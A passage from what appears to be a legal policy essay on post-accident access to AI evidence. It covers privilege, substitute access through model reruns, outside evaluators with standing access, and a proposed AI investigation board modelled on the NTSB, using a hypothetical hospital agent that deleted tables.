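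Its most useful idea is that one kind of access can often replace another. Suppose the company refuses to give record D to the patient but lets her expert query the model. If she claims that the agent was defective, her expert might prove it with 200 reruns, and she would not need the report. If she claims that the company carelessly gave the agent permission to delete tables, querying the model will not show who made that decision. The company could then give her the permission history and let her question the engineer, which would provide most of the facts while keeping the consultant's analysis confidential.

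The test would not override privilege, because federal discovery covers only unprivileged material. It could weaken her claim to the facts in record D, because the company would argue that querying the model gave her a substantial equivalent of the report, so she had no substantial need for it. That argument is reasonable for the failure rate, but not for a question that only the company's records can answer.

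### Evaluators with standing access

All these proposals leave the company in control of its evidence until something goes wrong. Lawmakers could instead require AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access, so that evaluators could see tests and safeguards before an accident gave lawyers a reason to take charge of them.

An outsider with broad access can find errors that no injured person could. Cen and colleagues describe MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. Each claimant saw only one accusation, with no explanation of how the system had reached it. The state's auditor reviewed 22,000 cases and found an error rate of 93%. But the audit came after the system had stopped running without human involvement, and standing access might have exposed the problem sooner.

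However, when evaluators see evidence in confidence, readers cannot check their conclusions. Suppose a company publishes a report saying it monitors its agents well, but shows outside evaluators examples it left out of the report. If those examples convince the evaluators that the monitoring is weak, they can publish that conclusion, but readers cannot see the examples behind it.

The same problem would arise after an accident if an evaluator had seen record C under a confidentiality agreement. A law on standing access would therefore need to specify what evaluators may tell investigators and whether a patient can subpoena the evaluators.

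Evaluators might also become too close to the companies they study. Public funding and fixed terms could make them more independent, though they would still need the companies' engineers to explain their systems.

Privilege is a smaller obstacle here because evaluators mostly need models, logs and test results. If they asked for a lawyer's analysis, sharing it with them might waive attorney-client privilege, unless Congress extended the protection banks have when they share documents with their supervisors. A law that covered only frontier developers might not apply to the hospital's supplier if the supplier had built its agent on another firm's model.

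### An investigation board for AI

A public board could investigate companies of any size. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2016 for independent oversight of algorithms, including reviews after disasters, and later called for a National Algorithms Safety Board. Such a board could have powers over AI accidents like those the National Transportation Safety Board has over transport accidents.

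A board that investigated every faulty chatbot would soon run out of staff, so it could instead choose accidents with lessons for many users, such as one caused by a fault in an agent that 200 other hospitals rely on. It could also borrow specialists from the relevant regulator, which would help answer the objection that AI is used in too many industries for one board to understand them all. A health regulator, for example, would know more about hospital scheduling.

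The board would not need to override legal privilege if it could require a company to preserve the failed system and had the skill to test it. Its engineers could rerun the deletion and write their own version of record D. Congress could also let the company share the original report with the board without waiving privilege.

To encourage cooperation, Congress might bar the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits, as it has done for transport accidents. The other hospitals could then learn the cause within weeks. The injured patient could read the conclusions too, but she would still have to pay her own expert to prove the cause in court.
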